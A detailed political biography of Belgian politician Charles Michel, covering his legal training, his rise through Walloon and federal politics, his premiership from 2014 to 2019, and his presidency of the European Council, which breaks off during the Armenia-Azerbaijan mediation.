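# Charles Michel: from Belgian Prime Minister to President of the European Council

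## Law studies, legal career and rise in Belgian politics, 1991–2014

Charles Michel, born in Namur on 21 December 1975, is a Belgian lawyer and French-speaking liberal politician. He was Prime Minister of Belgium from October 2014 to October 2019 and President of the European Council, where the leaders of the European Union's member states meet, from December 2019 to November 2024. Before becoming prime minister, he sat on a provincial council at 18, in the federal parliament at 23 and in the regional government of Wallonia at 24. He then became mayor of Wavre, spent three years as federal minister for development cooperation and took over his party, the Mouvement Réformateur (MR), in February 2011. In 2026 he returned to law at an arbitration firm in Paris.

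### Belgium's levels of government and the EU's institutions

Belgium is a federal state. The federal government and parliament handle justice, defence, social security and most taxation. The three regions are Dutch-speaking Flanders in the north, mainly French-speaking Wallonia in the south, and bilingual Brussels. Each has its own government for territorial matters such as planning, transport and the supervision of local authorities. Three language communities run education and culture. Provinces and municipalities come below the regions. Regional ministers, including Wallonia's, do not answer to the federal government on matters within their region's powers.

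Belgium's parties are also split by language. The liberals, for example, have two parties, the French-speaking MR and the Dutch-speaking Open VLD, which court separate voters. Since no large party covers the whole country, every federal government is a coalition of parties from both sides of the language border. After an election, the king usually asks an *informateur* to find out which parties could work together, and then asks a *formateur*, who often becomes prime minister, to form the government.

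Three European bodies also matter for Michel's career, and two of them have similar names. The European Council consists of the member states' heads of state or government, its own president and the president of the Commission. It sets the EU's direction but does not pass laws. The Council of the EU is made up of national ministers, who adopt laws together with the European Parliament. The European Commission is the EU's executive and normally the only institution that can propose laws. As Belgian prime minister, Michel was a member of the European Council for five years before he chaired it.

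### The law degree and the Brussels Bar

Michel has given two slightly different accounts of choosing law. In *After power, after Europe*, a spring 2026 interview with The Brussels Times, he recalled "a very strong certainty" at about 12 that he wanted to be a lawyer. He had given his biographer a less settled account a decade earlier. According to *Charles Michel Le jeune Premier* (Mouton, 2015), he was very tempted by drama when he left secondary school and came close to studying theatre and law at once. He dropped theatre because many students failed the first year of law and he wanted to be sure of passing.

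Michel studied at the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB) and finished in 1998. The Prime Minister of Belgium's *Biography*, archived from his time in office, lists a law degree from the ULB and the University of Amsterdam together. He went to Amsterdam under Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, so this was probably one degree with a period abroad rather than two degrees. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Charles Michel* quotes his summary of the stay, "I went there as a Belgian, and left as a committed European."

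Sources disagree about when Michel joined the Brussels Bar. The Prime Minister of Belgium's page describes him as a lawyer there "since 1998". The Chancellery of the Prime Minister's *Charles Michel* gives the same starting year and no end date, and the World Health Summit's speaker profile also says he became a lawyer after his studies. But the Delphi Economic Forum's *Charles Michel*, a biography for a 2026 conference, lists him as a member of the bar from 2003 to 2014. Belgian lawyers serve a traineeship of about three years before full admission. If Michel began his in 1998, entering parliament in 1999 and government in 2000 might well have delayed his full admission until 2003, though none of the biographies confirms this.

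Whichever date is correct, Michel always combined law with politics. If he joined in 1998, he was already vice-chairman of a provincial council, and he entered parliament about a year later and took his first ministry about two years later. If he joined in 2003, he was already a Walloon minister, and his membership overlapped with his posts in Wavre, more than three years as a federal minister and the leadership of his party, until he became prime minister.

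The evidence best supports describing Michel as a "lawyer by training". His bar membership gave him the right to practise but does not show how much he did so, and the biographies name no law firm, field of law or case. If he did substantial legal work, it was most likely from 1998 to 2000 or between his two ministerial posts, from 2004 to 2007, but this is inferred from gaps in his political calendar.

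Michel later returned to the legal profession. Clay Arbitration (2026), a Paris firm that handles large international disputes, announced his arrival in a press release circulating by 15 March 2026. Its founder, Thomas Clay, wrote that Michel wished to reconnect with his first vocation and would take part in the firm's daily work on cases. His title there is Senior Counsel, though The Brussels Times' *Ex-President Charles Michel joins Paris-based law firm* (2026) calls him a "senior advisor". The work covers arbitration, mediation and negotiation in disputes that involve states, institutions and companies. The firm justifies hiring him almost entirely by his record as a negotiator in office. Its press release lists the EU budget, the post-pandemic recovery plan and the sanctions on Russia, but does not mention his years at the bar.

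### Jodoigne, the province and parliament

Michel joined the Young Liberals of Jodoigne, a small town in Walloon Brabant, in 1991 and chaired them from 1992 to 1999. The youth section gave him practice and contacts but no public power. In 1994, at 18, he won a seat on the council of Walloon Brabant, the province south-east of Brussels, and from 1995 he was its vice-chairman. Belgian provinces have modest budgets and few powers. He had held elected office for four years by the time he graduated, so the World Health Summit profile is misleading when it says he decided to run for election soon after university.

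In June 1999, Michel entered the federal parliament at age 23. New members of the governing majority there mostly support what the coalition partners have agreed. He left in October 2000 to become Walloon minister for interior affairs and the civil service, and was at that point the youngest regional minister in Belgium's history.

### Louis Michel

Critics have long attributed Charles Michel's rapid rise to help from his father, Louis Michel. Louis, a bricklayer's son and language teacher, became an alderman in Jodoigne in 1977, a member of parliament in 1978 and mayor in 1983. He led the French-speaking liberal party, a forerunner of the MR, from 1982 to 1990 and again from 1995 to 1999. In July 1999 he became foreign minister and deputy prime minister. Some biographies wrongly list him as interior minister, a post his son held in the Walloon government. Louis later served as a European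 commissioner and a member of the European Parliament.

The evidence for Louis Michel's influence is strongest at the start of his son's career. Charles Michel told The Brussels Times that a friend of his father's put his name on the list for his first election as a gesture of support. Charles also had the advantage of standing in Walloon Brabant, where his father's party had become the leading party. Louis recalled to Mouton that when he began in the province, the party stood at 11% and had one of the 90 provincial councillors, and that he built it up through local campaigning and a weekly surgery in the yard of the family home. Louis was the party's president when Charles won his seat in parliament in 1999, and deputy prime minister when Charles became a minister the next year.

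In 2000 Michel responded by asking people to judge him on his acts and on his first name. In 2026 he said that a parent in politics "has an impact on you," but "it doesn't mean you will follow the same path." He also pointed to his father's poor background and said he was the first in the family to attend university. This is a fair reply to the charge that he was born to the job, but it hardly addresses the more specific charge that his father created opportunities for him. Louis Michel insists that his son owes his success only to himself, but he is not a neutral witness. Mouton takes a position in between, saying that Louis made it much easier for his son to get started but was later at times a hindrance and an embarrassment. For a while Louis turned down media invitations because each appearance revived talk of Charles as *le fils de*, "the son of".

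### Walloon minister, 2000–2004

The Walloon interior minister supervises municipalities and provinces and deals with their finances. The post's responsibilities grew while Michel held it. The 2001 state reform transferred municipal matters to the regions, which allowed Wallonia to write its own rules for local government instead of working within federal ones (Reynaert and Pilet, 2019, *L'évolution institutionnelle de la commune en Flandre et en Wallonie*).

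SPW Intérieur (2023), the Walloon administration for local authorities, lists several decisions from Michel's term, including corrective measures and a "Tonus" plan for municipalities in financial difficulty in 2001, and a partnership contract between the region and the provinces in 2002. These fell within Michel's field, but they were acts of the whole government, and the list does not record who designed them. In April 2004 the government also combined the scattered legislation on local authorities into a single code, without changing its substance. During the same legislature, it failed at the harder task of reforming the Municipalities Fund, a regional grant divided among the municipalities by formula. Wallonia reformed the fund only in 2008.

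In the civil service half of his job, Michel worked on a project to simplify administration. He ran it jointly with the minister-president, according to *Les décisions les plus importantes pour la Wallonie en 2001* (Van Cauwenberghe, Kubla and colleagues, 2002), the Walloon ministers' account of their main decisions that year. The project produced a new simplification office and an early e-government programme called "Wall on line".

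He lost the post in July 2004, after regional elections. Mouton describes a preliminary agreement between the liberals and the French-speaking Socialists (PS), signed before a notary who was a freemason. The agreement collapsed, and the liberals went into opposition in Wallonia. Mouton traces the hostility between the MR and the PS from that episode to 2014, when Michel formed a federal government without the Socialists.

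### Wavre and development cooperation

That same month Michel became an alderman in Wavre, in charge of municipal companies and town planning. He was also the MR's spokesman until 2011. On 1 December 2006 he became mayor, which put him at the head of an executive for the first time. Belgian mayors lead the municipal executive and are responsible for public order.

Sources disagree on how long Michel was mayor of Wavre. The World Health Summit profile gives 2014 as the end of his term, while Club de Madrid, an association of former heads of state and government, credits him with twelve years, which would take him to 2018. A Belgian mayor who joins a government can keep the title while a colleague does the work, so the twelve years likely include time when Michel was mayor in name only.

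On 21 December 2007, his thirty-second birthday, Michel became federal minister for development cooperation, responsible for Belgium's aid to poorer countries. This responsibility had nearly passed from the federal government to the regions and communities. In the ministers' survey of 2002, the Walloon minister-president was still preparing for a transfer in 2004. For Michel's first year and a half in office, his father was European commissioner for development and humanitarian aid.

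This is the thinnest part of his record. Biographies from the Prime Minister of Belgium, the Chancellery of the Prime Minister and Club de Madrid all list the post, but none mentions a decision he made in it. The politics of those years partly explains this. Michel served in four governments under three prime ministers, and the last government resigned in April 2010. It then stayed on as a caretaker government, limited to current business until a successor took over, and he remained in it until he left. Still, he had been a full minister for more than two years before that, and later biographies that are otherwise generous record no decisions from that period either.

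### The fight for the MR

By then Michel was focused on his own party. Didier Reynders, the finance minister, had led the MR since 2004. After the party did poorly in the 2009 regional elections, Michel and others demanded that Reynders resign as leader. He stayed on, but gave up the leadership after the party lost more ground in the federal election of June 2010. The Belgian press later called the affair a putsch, and Mouton calls it a "civil war" in his chapter heading.

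Reynders was not on the ballot when party members chose his successor in January 2011. Michel's opponent was Daniel Bacquelaine, another MR politician. Michel won by fewer than 2,000 of about 18,000 votes, so he took at most some 56%. He had won clearly, but the party was divided. Louis Michel's name and network surely helped his son, but this vote tested Charles Michel in a way that no earlier step in his career had. His father no longer led the party, and members had a real alternative in Bacquelaine, who received thousands of votes.

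Michel took over as party leader from Reynders on 14 February 2011 and left the government, where his friend Olivier Chastel replaced him. The broadcaster BRF reported that at the handover Michel called Reynders his teacher and an exceptional figure with a marked sense of the state. The courtesy was useful because Reynders stayed on as a minister and later became one of Michel's deputies. Chastel has said that Michel thinks so long about consequences that he sometimes struggles to decide, but that he does not change his mind once he has decided.

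A Belgian party leader negotiates coalitions and has a large say in who becomes a minister, so the post carries more weight than many ministries. In the month Michel took over the MR, according to Mouton, the leaders of the MR and of the Flemish nationalist N-VA met to prepare an alternative majority in parliament for stricter rules on family reunification. Ten months later, Michel took the MR into a six-party coalition with its old adversaries under the Socialist Elio Di Rupo. A party congress on 3 December 2011, photographed in *BELGIUM-POLITICS* (Krakowski, 2011), approved the coalition. After the May 2014 election, the king made Michel informateur on 27 June and co-formateur with the Flemish Christian Democrat Kris Peeters on 22 July. The talks ended on 11 October with Michel as prime minister.

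## Prime Minister of Belgium, 2014–2019

A Belgian prime minister chairs the cabinet, but the coalition parties pick their own ministers and the cabinet decides by consensus, so any partner can hold up a decision. Michel's party had only 20 of the 150 seats in the Chamber, the lower house of the federal parliament.

### The coalition talks of 2014

In the election of 25 May 2014, the MR took 9.6% of the vote nationally and about a quarter in Wallonia. The N-VA came first with 20.3%, so King Philippe first asked its leader, Bart De Wever, to act as informateur. De Wever wanted a centre-right government with the MR and two Christian Democratic parties, the Flemish CD&V and the French-speaking cdH. On 24 June he sent them a text that left out constitutional reform. CD&V and the MR were willing to negotiate on it, but the cdH refused, and the king released De Wever from his task the next day.

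Michel took over on 27 June. The Socialists and the cdH had already begun to form a Walloon government without his party, the MR, which left the federal government as its only realistic way into major office. He spent almost four weeks consulting party leaders, employers and unions, but the cdH still refused to join a coalition with the N-VA, CD&V and the MR. Without it, the three parties had 71 seats, five short of a majority.

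Open VLD, the Flemish liberal party, had insisted on joining both the federal and the Flemish governments or neither. The deadlock ended on 22 July, when the N-VA and CD&V let the party into the Flemish talks. Its 14 seats would give a federal coalition 85 seats in total. The king then made Michel co-formateur with Kris Peeters of CD&V, the outgoing head of the Flemish government, whom most people expected to become prime minister.

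Peeters lost the job because none of the other parties would let CD&V have both the premiership and Belgium's seat on the new European Commission. CD&V insisted on nominating Marianne Thyssen, a member of the European Parliament, for the Commission, while the MR wanted the post for Didier Reynders. The Commission's incoming president, Jean-Claude Juncker, also preferred Thyssen, since she came from his political family and he needed more women. In early September, CD&V chose the Commission seat. BRF reported that Peeters and Michel jointly announced that Thyssen would go to the Commission and a liberal would lead the government. They did not name the new prime minister, and VRT NWS's *Marianne Thyssen Belgium's European Commission candidate* noted that it could still be a French-speaker or a Fleming.

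Michel had a stronger claim to the premiership than his fellow liberals in Open VLD because his party, the MR, had more seats, he was already leading the talks, and he spoke fluent Dutch. On 7 October, after meeting for more than 24 hours, the four parties agreed on their programme and confirmed him as prime minister. At 38, he was the youngest person to take the office since 1841.

| Party | Language | Seats won in 2014 | Cabinet posts | Seats won in 2019 |
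|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | Dutch | 33 | 5 | 25 |
| MR | French | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| CD&V | Dutch | 18 | 3 | 12 |
| Open VLD | Dutch | 14 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | | 85 | 18 | 63 |

The coalition held 65 of the 87 Dutch-speaking seats but only 20 of the 63 French-speaking ones. Belgian law does not require a majority in each language group, though parties usually want one. The constitution does require equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, so the MR filled seven of the 14 full ministries by itself. *Belgium*, a yearly account of the country's politics by Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues (2015), records that the coalition was nicknamed "Swedish", after the liberals' blue, the N-VA's yellow and the Christian Democrats' cross, and "kamikaze", because of the risk the MR was taking with French-speaking voters. The French-speaking Socialists went into opposition after 26 years in federal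 government.

Casert (2014), in *Belgium swears in new Prime Minister Charles Michel*, stressed that the N-VA let a French speaker lead despite its own large victory. The party had also made a bigger concession by shelving its demands for more Flemish autonomy until the 2019 election. In return, it got the interior, finance, defence and asylum portfolios and a government without Socialists.

### Taxes, pensions and labour law

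With constitutional reform set aside, the four parties concentrated on the economy, where they agreed most. In April 2015 parliament suspended one round of automatic cost-of-living wage increases. In July it raised the legal pension age from 65 to 66 in 2025 and to 67 in 2030. The government also tightened the conditions for early retirement.

The central measure was the "tax shift", which moved part of the tax burden from wages to consumption and some income from capital. Friends of Europe's *Is Belgium's tax reform a breakthrough?* put its value at €7.2 billion. According to Lexgo's *Tax Shift and Budget 2016 Agreement* (2015), the plan was to lower employers' social security contributions from 33% to 25% of wages in three phases from January 2016. Employees paid less too, while taxes rose on diesel, tobacco, alcohol, soft drinks and electricity. VRT NWS's *Lowest net salaries have risen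 the most* calculated that a single person without children on €25,000 a year took home €1,150 more than in 2015, while a married parent of two on €125,000 gained about €445.

A second reform, adopted in 2017, cut the corporate tax rate from 33.9% to 25% between 2018 and 2020, with a 20% rate on the first €100,000 of profit for smaller firms. The government meant to pay for the cut by limiting deductions. It also shortened notice periods for new employees, loosened the rules on overtime and part-time work, and extended "flexi-jobs", lightly taxed side jobs for people who already have work.

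The unions began protesting before the laws were passed, with a national demonstration within a month of the government taking office and a general strike on 15 December 2014 that brought the country to a standstill. About 100,000 people marched in Brussels on the government's first anniversary. Protests continued in every later year of the coalition, and those in 2018 were mainly about pensions. The opposition criticized the spending cuts and the higher pension age. In 2017 the government dismissed the strikes as political actions that the Socialists were exploiting.

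Judges objected that the government had left judicial posts vacant to save money, even though the law fixed the number of posts. In 2016 Jean de Codt, Belgium's most senior magistrate, said a state that bargained over the funding of its courts was behaving like a "rogue state".

### What the employment and deficit figures showed

Michel summed up his programme as "jobs, jobs, jobs", and employment rose. *Key Policy Insights*, part of the OECD's 2020 survey of Belgium, credited recent reforms with supporting a "job-rich" recovery. Unemployment fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2019, the lowest in four decades. But the employment rate was only 65%, against an OECD average of 69%, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Belgium* (2020), a summary of the survey. It also reported that 49% of the unemployed had been out of work for more than a year.

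Michel's own contribution to job growth is harder to measure. The economy added 69,000 jobs in 2017, according to Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues in *Belgium*, and 61,000 in 2018, many of them part-time or flexible. In *Betaalt de taxshift zichzelf terug?* ("Does the tax shift pay for itself?"), Capéau, Decoster and colleagues at KU Leuven used a simulation model to estimate that the tax shift created between 65,000 and 92,000 extra jobs from 2016 to 2020. They warned that this estimate was too high because the government had not fully paid for the tax cut. The reform probably helped, but its estimated effect over five years is smaller than the job growth of 2017 and 2018 alone, and a general recovery in Europe must explain much of the rest. People without work lost out because they paid the higher consumption taxes but had no wages on which to save tax.

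The budget deficit fell from about 3% of GDP in 2014 to 0.7% in 2018, partly because companies paid their corporate tax earlier, a gain that was partly temporary. The funding shortfall was visible in the OECD's measure of the underlying deficit, which excludes such effects and the business cycle. This deficit rose from 1.2% of GDP in 2017 to 1.7% in 2018 and 1.9% in 2019, although the coalition had originally aimed for structural balance by 2018. Public debt was still close to 100% of GDP.

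Outside assessments mostly supported the direction of the reforms but questioned their size or funding. *The 2017 Country Report on Belgium* (European Commission, 2017) called the tax reform a step in the right direction but questioned whether it was budget-neutral. *SGI2016 Belgium* (Sustainable Governance Indicators, 2016) judged that tax policy alone could not quickly speed up growth, and mentioned critics who found the reforms too timid. The OECD found that, even after the tax shift, an average single worker in Belgium faced the highest labour tax burden of any member country, at 52.7% of labour costs in 2018.

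### Digital policy and the investment pact

Michel left digital policy to ministers from Open VLD. The Belgian government's *The new federal Government* lists Alexander De Croo, a deputy prime minister, as responsible for the digital agenda and telecoms from 2014. De Croo's *Digital Belgium* plan of 2015 set targets for 2020, including 1,000 new start-ups and 50,000 new jobs. When De Croo became finance minister in December 2018, his party colleague Philippe De Backer took over the digital portfolio. AI 4 Belgium, a group of researchers, companies and officials that the two ministers had backed, published recommendations on artificial intelligence only in March 2019, when the government was a caretaker and could not start a large new programme.

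Michel launched the National Pact for Strategic Investments in 2016 as his own initiative. Its committee, made up largely of business leaders, reported in September 2018 and called for about €150 billion of public and private investment by 2030. The pact covered the digital transition, cybersecurity, education, health care, energy and mobility. The sum was an estimate of what the country needed, not a federal budget, and much of the public share would have had to come from the regions. Michel lost his majority three months after the report.

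### The attacks of 22 March 2016

Michel spent much of the middle of his term dealing with Islamist terrorism. In January 2015 Belgium won praise for breaking up a terrorist cell in Verviers. After the Paris attacks of 13 November, foreign critics called Belgium the weak link in Europe's defences because several of the attackers had lived in the Brussels municipality of Molenbeek. From 21 to 26 November the authorities kept Brussels at the highest alert level, with soldiers in nearly empty streets.

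On 22 March 2016, bombers killed 32 people and injured more than 300 at Brussels airport and on a metro train at Maelbeek station. Turkey then disclosed that it had detained one of the bombers in 2015 and warned Belgium about him. The interior minister, Jan Jambon of the N-VA, and the justice minister, Koen Geens of CD&V, both offered to resign. Michel refused, which kept two of his coalition partners in place but also meant that neither minister lost his job over the failure. The transport minister, Jacqueline Galant of the MR, left in April after a series of scandals, some about airport security.

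Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues in *Belgium* (2017) describe the security measures that followed: more street cameras, a new service to protect sensitive sites and a continued army presence. The alert stayed at the second-highest level through 2017. That year parliament amended the constitution so that police could hold a suspect for 48 hours, instead of 24, without a judge's order.

### Wallonia and the trade agreement with Canada

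In October 2016, a dispute over CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, showed how little a Belgian prime minister can do when a region disagrees. Michel's government supported the agreement, which was due to be signed on 27 October. But CETA also covered matters that belong to Belgium's regions and communities, so the federal government could not sign for Belgium without their consent, and the EU needed every member state's signature.

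On 14 October the Walloon parliament voted against giving that consent. Paul Magnette, the Socialist who led the Walloon government, objected mainly to the tribunals where foreign investors could sue states, and he wanted more protection for farmers. He governed with the cdH, so the two French-speaking parties that Michel's coalition had left in opposition now held a veto over his foreign policy. Michel could not legally overrule them because, as the OECD explains, Belgium's federal, regional and community governments have equal standing. The prime minister has to negotiate with the other governments in a joint committee.

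On 24 October Michel told Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council, that Belgium could not sign, and the summit with Canada did not take place as planned. The Belgian governments reached a deal on 27 October. It left the trade agreement almost unchanged, but Magnette won a declaration on how Belgium understood the agreement and a commitment that the country would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investment tribunals were lawful. The regional parliaments then agreed, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October, three days late. In 2019 the court found the tribunals compatible with EU law.

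As with CETA, Belgium was internally divided at the 2015 Paris climate conference. It arrived without an agreement on how to share out its emission cuts, and its ministers reached one only just before the conference ended.

### The fall of the government

The expected fight between Flemings and French-speakers in the cabinet hardly happened, and the worst disputes were among the three Flemish parties. In October 2017 Peeters walked out of the budget talks overnight, and Michel had to postpone his annual speech to parliament by five days. Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues report in *Belgium* (2016) that most observers saw Michel as a compromise-maker and De Wever as the real leader behind the scenes. Michel's popularity rose in Flanders and stayed low among French-speakers.

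Migration finally split the coalition. Theo Francken of the N-VA, the minister for asylum and migration, had taken a hard line that the other partners broadly supported, even when his decision to invite Sudanese officials to identify migrants in Brussels caused an outcry in 2017. The break came over the UN's Global Compact for Migration, a non-binding text on international cooperation. In September 2018 Michel announced that Belgium would support the compact, which the N-VA had at first accepted. After doing badly in local elections on 14 October, the N-VA turned against the text later that month in an attempt to win voters back (Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues, *Belgium*, 2019).

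Michel then looked for support outside his coalition, and in early December the MR, CD&V and Open VLD voted with opposition parties for a resolution backing the compact. The N-VA still demanded that he not sign. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service on European affairs, Michel answered that he would go to the conference in Marrakesh himself and protect Belgium's international credibility. The N-VA's ministers resigned on 9 December. Michel gave their portfolios to the remaining partners the same day and continued to govern with 52 of 150 seats. On 10 December he told the conference that a large majority of his parliament supported the compact and that Belgium would be on the right side of history.

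The majority for the compact did not extend to anything else. Michel had not formally resigned, so his government was still legally that of 2014. He argued that it needed no new vote of confidence, but several parties wanted one. The N-VA set conditions for further support, including possible constitutional changes, which Michel rejected as "unacceptable", according to The Times of Israel's *Belgian prime minister resigns over migration pact*. He then asked the left-wing opposition to support him case by case until the election in May, but the Socialists and Greens tabled a motion of no confidence. Michel resigned on 18 December, before parliament could vote on it. "My call did not convince," he said, according to VICE. The king accepted his resignation three days later.

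Michel's defenders can say that he gave up his majority for a principle. A Politico commentary, reposted in *12 December 2018* (2018), took roughly this view and described his gamble as a choice between Emmanuel Macron's liberal, pro-European camp and the populism of Viktor Orbán. He had given his word abroad, parliament agreed with him, and he could have kept his government by staying away from Marrakesh. Critics can say that he miscalculated by then trying to govern with 52 seats, which left him needing 24 more votes for every law. He was seeking them five months before an election, from parties that had fought his programme for four years, and he had little to offer them. Principle explains his decision on the compact well, but the plan for a minority government, which lasted nine days, looks like a mistake.

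After that, Michel led a caretaker government. Parliament passed a provisional budget so that the state could keep spending in early 2019. European Sources Online's *Belgian Prime Minister resigns following government crisis* (2018) gave the election on 26 May as the expected end of the caretaker government, but it lasted much longer.

Both sides of the quarrel lost seats in the election. The MR fell from 20 seats to 14 and the N-VA from 33 to 25. The far-right Vlaams Belang, which also opposed the compact, rose from three to 18, so the N-VA's turn on migration had not won its voters back. Attempts to form a new government failed for months, with the N-VA and the French-speaking Socialists unable to agree (Rihoux, Vandeleene and colleagues, 2020, *Belgium*). Michel stayed on as caretaker even after EU leaders chose him in July as the next president of the European Council. On 27 October 2019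 he handed over to his budget minister, Sophie Wilmès of the MR, who became the first woman to lead a Belgian government.

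## President of the European Council, 2019–2024

Michel took office on 1 December 2019. As in Belgium, where he had governed with three coalition partners, he had to find agreement among people he could not command. He now chaired meetings of 28 national leaders, or 27 after the United Kingdom left in January 2020, and no longer had ministers or a parliamentary majority of his own.

### The powers of the office

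Article 15 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) sets out the president's role. EU leaders elect the president by qualified majority for two and a half years, renewable once, and can remove him in the same way for serious misconduct. He may not hold national office. He convenes and chairs the leaders' meetings, prepares them with the president of the Commission, tries to bring about consensus and reports to the European Parliament afterwards. He also represents the EU abroad "at his level", which in practice means with presidents and prime ministers, while the High Representative runs day-to-day foreign policy.

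The European Council cannot pass laws. It normally decides by consensus, so a single leader can block a decision. Its president has no vote, even when the national leaders do, as Drachenberg (2022) explains in *Role and election of the President of the European Council*. Herman Van Rompuy, the Belgian who first held the full-time post, called its formal powers "rather vague, even meagre" and thought a lot depended on how the holder used them. The president's practical tools are the agenda, the timing of summits and the first draft of the conclusions, the text that leaders agree at the end. Because the leaders negotiate over his draft, he can shape a compromise before they accept it.

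### Election in 2019 and re-election in 2022

Michel got the job as part of a bargain over four posts. On 2 July 2019, after three days of talks, EU leaders settled on the German Christian Democrat Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, Christine Lagarde of France for the European Central Bank, the Spanish Socialist Josep Borrell as High Representative and Michel, a liberal, for the European Council. The Brussels Times reported the outcome under the headline *European Council agrees on package deal of compromise candidates*. In *Remarks by President Donald Tusk after the special meeting* (2019), Tusk, the outgoing president, stressed that the package had two women and two men and that nobody had opposed it, although Germany abstained on the Commission post.

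According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU leaders name Belgian Prime Minister Charles Michel new European Council president*, Michel had not been the favourite, but his supporters included the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He had five years' experience of the leaders' meetings, and the liberals needed one of the top posts. These factors evidently mattered more than his party's losses in Belgium five weeks earlier.

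The leaders gave him a second term on 24 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Agence Europe's *Charles Michel re-elected until end of November 2024* (2022) reported that the liberals had put up no candidate for the presidency of the European Parliament that January in order to secure his re-election. This was part of the reason he had no rival, so the vote is weak evidence of how highly the leaders rated his first term.

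### The budget and recovery deal of July 2020

Michel's first major task was the EU's budget for 2021–2027. Britain's departure had left a gap of some €60 billion to €75 billion over the seven years. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, known as the "frugal four", all paid in more than they received and wanted to hold spending to 1% of the EU's national income. Southern and eastern members wanted to protect regional aid and farm payments. Michel proposed 1.074% and called a summit for 20 February 2020. He met the leaders one by one through the night, but neither camp yet had a reason to compromise, and they went home the next day without a deal.

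In response to the pandemic, Macron and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, proposed on 18 May 2020 that the EU borrow €500 billion and give it as grants to the worst-hit regions and sectors, an approach Germany had long resisted. The Commission followed on 27 May with a €750 billion recovery plan of €500 billion in grants and €250 billion in loans. Joint borrowing was therefore not Michel's idea, and Germany, the most important government, had changed its mind before he produced his own draft.

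He published that draft on 10 July, with something in it for each camp:

- It kept the €750 billion and the Commission's split between grants and loans, as Italy and Spain wanted.
- It trimmed the ordinary budget to about €1,074 billion and kept the rebates that Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden received on their contributions.
- It held back 30% of the grants from the main recovery fund until 2023, so that the EU could divide them according to the economic damage countries had actually suffered.
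- It let national ministers approve each country's spending plan by qualified majority, so that no single government could block one.

By the time the summit opened on 17 July, Finland had sided with the frugal four. Italy and Spain needed grants because loans would add to their debts. The frugal governments wanted far fewer grants, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, also wanted any government to be able to stop payments to a country that failed to reform. Michel met leaders separately and in small groups, then presented new figures to the whole group.

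| Stage in 2020 | Grants (€ billion) | Loans (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 27 May | 500 | 250 |
| Michel's draft, 10 July | 500 | 250 |
| Michel's offer, 18 July | 450 | 300 |
| Final agreement, 21 July | 390 | 360 |

The compromise on control of the money was an "emergency brake". A government with serious doubts about another country's reforms could ask the leaders to discuss them, which would normally delay payment by up to three months, but it could not veto the payment. The frugal countries also got bigger rebates. Austria's rose from €237 million a year in Michel's draft to €565 million.

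The leaders agreed at dawn on 21 July, after four nights. Together, the €750 billion for recovery and the seven-year budget came to about €1.8 trillion. The Commission would borrow the recovery money on the markets, and the EU would repay it by 2058.

The €110 billion cut in grants came from EU-level programmes, such as research, health, investment support and help for coal regions. The grants that went straight to governments through the main recovery fund rose slightly, from €310 billion to €312.5 billion. This made it easier to win support for the deal, since every leader could take national money home and only von der Leyen, who had no vote, was there to speak for the common programmes.

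Michel deserves credit for the sequence of offers and for the brake, without which the Dutch might well have refused. But the agreement left open how far the EU could withhold money from governments that undermined the rule of law. Hungary and Poland blocked the package over this in November, and the German government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, negotiated much of the December compromise that released it. The European Parliament, whose consent the budget needed, won another €16 billion for EU programmes.

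### Ukraine and enlargement

Michel had shown an interest in Ukraine before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. He visited the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, about a year earlier, and in August 2021 he attended the Crimea Platform, a Ukrainian conference on the occupied peninsula. He told The Brussels Times that many leaders at the time did not want to be seen with President Volodymyr Zelensky.

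After Russia invaded Ukraine, Michel's job was to keep 27 governments behind sanctions that each of them could veto. Hungary held up an embargo on Russian oil for weeks, until the leaders agreed at a summit on 30 May 2022 to exempt oil delivered by pipeline. That month Michel also called for the EU to confiscate frozen Russian assets to rebuild Ukraine, going further than most governments. By the end of his term, the EU had agreed to use only the profits from those assets.

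On 23 June 2022 EU leaders made Ukraine and Moldova candidates for EU membership. Michel recalls that two weeks earlier some of the most prominent leaders had privately called him crazy and told him it would never happen. He was an early advocate and put the decision on the agenda. But in the week before the summit the leaders of France, Germany and Italy had gone to Kyiv and backed Ukraine's candidacy, and the Commission had recommended it. Their support probably mattered more than his.

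In December 2023 the leaders agreed to open accession talks with Ukraine, after the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other 26 could decide. Seven weeks later Orbán dropped his veto on €50 billion of aid. The accession talks formally began in June 2024.

Michel had less success with a deadline for enlargement. In August 2023 he urged the EU and the candidate countries to be ready by 2030, arguing that a date would force both sides to prepare. A Commission spokeswoman, Arianna Podestà, replied that she did not see the need for a date and that it could undermine confidence in a merit-based process, according to Brussels Signal's *The feud intensifies EC furious after Michel attack on von der Leyen* (2023). EU leaders did not adopt 2030 as a common target during his term.

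### Mediation in Georgia and the South Caucasus

After Georgia's parliamentary election of October 2020, most of the opposition refused to take up its seats, saying the ruling party, Georgian Dream, had won through irregularities. The arrest of Nika Melia, leader of the largest opposition party, the United National Movement, made the crisis worse. Michel went to Tbilisi in March 2021 to start talks between the two sides, and he and Borrell then sent the Swedish diplomat Christian Danielsson to continue them.

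On 19 April, Georgian Dream and much of the opposition signed an agreement. It offered the opposition a share of parliamentary posts, electoral reform and an early national election if Georgian Dream won less than 43% in that autumn's local elections. Michel praised its "truly European spirit". But the United National Movement did not sign, and in July Georgian Dream pulled out, citing that refusal as one of its reasons. The agreement had brought opposition members back into parliament, but it lasted only about three months, and Michel had no way to hold the ruling party to it.

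Michel mediated between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had fought a war in 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan with a mainly Armenian population. From December 2021 to July 2023, he repeatedly hosted the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and the Azerbaijani president, Ilham Aliyev, in Brussels. At talks in Prague in October 2022, in which Macron also took part, the two leaders confirmed that they recognised each other's territorial integrity. The EU then sent civilian monitors to the Armenian side of the border.

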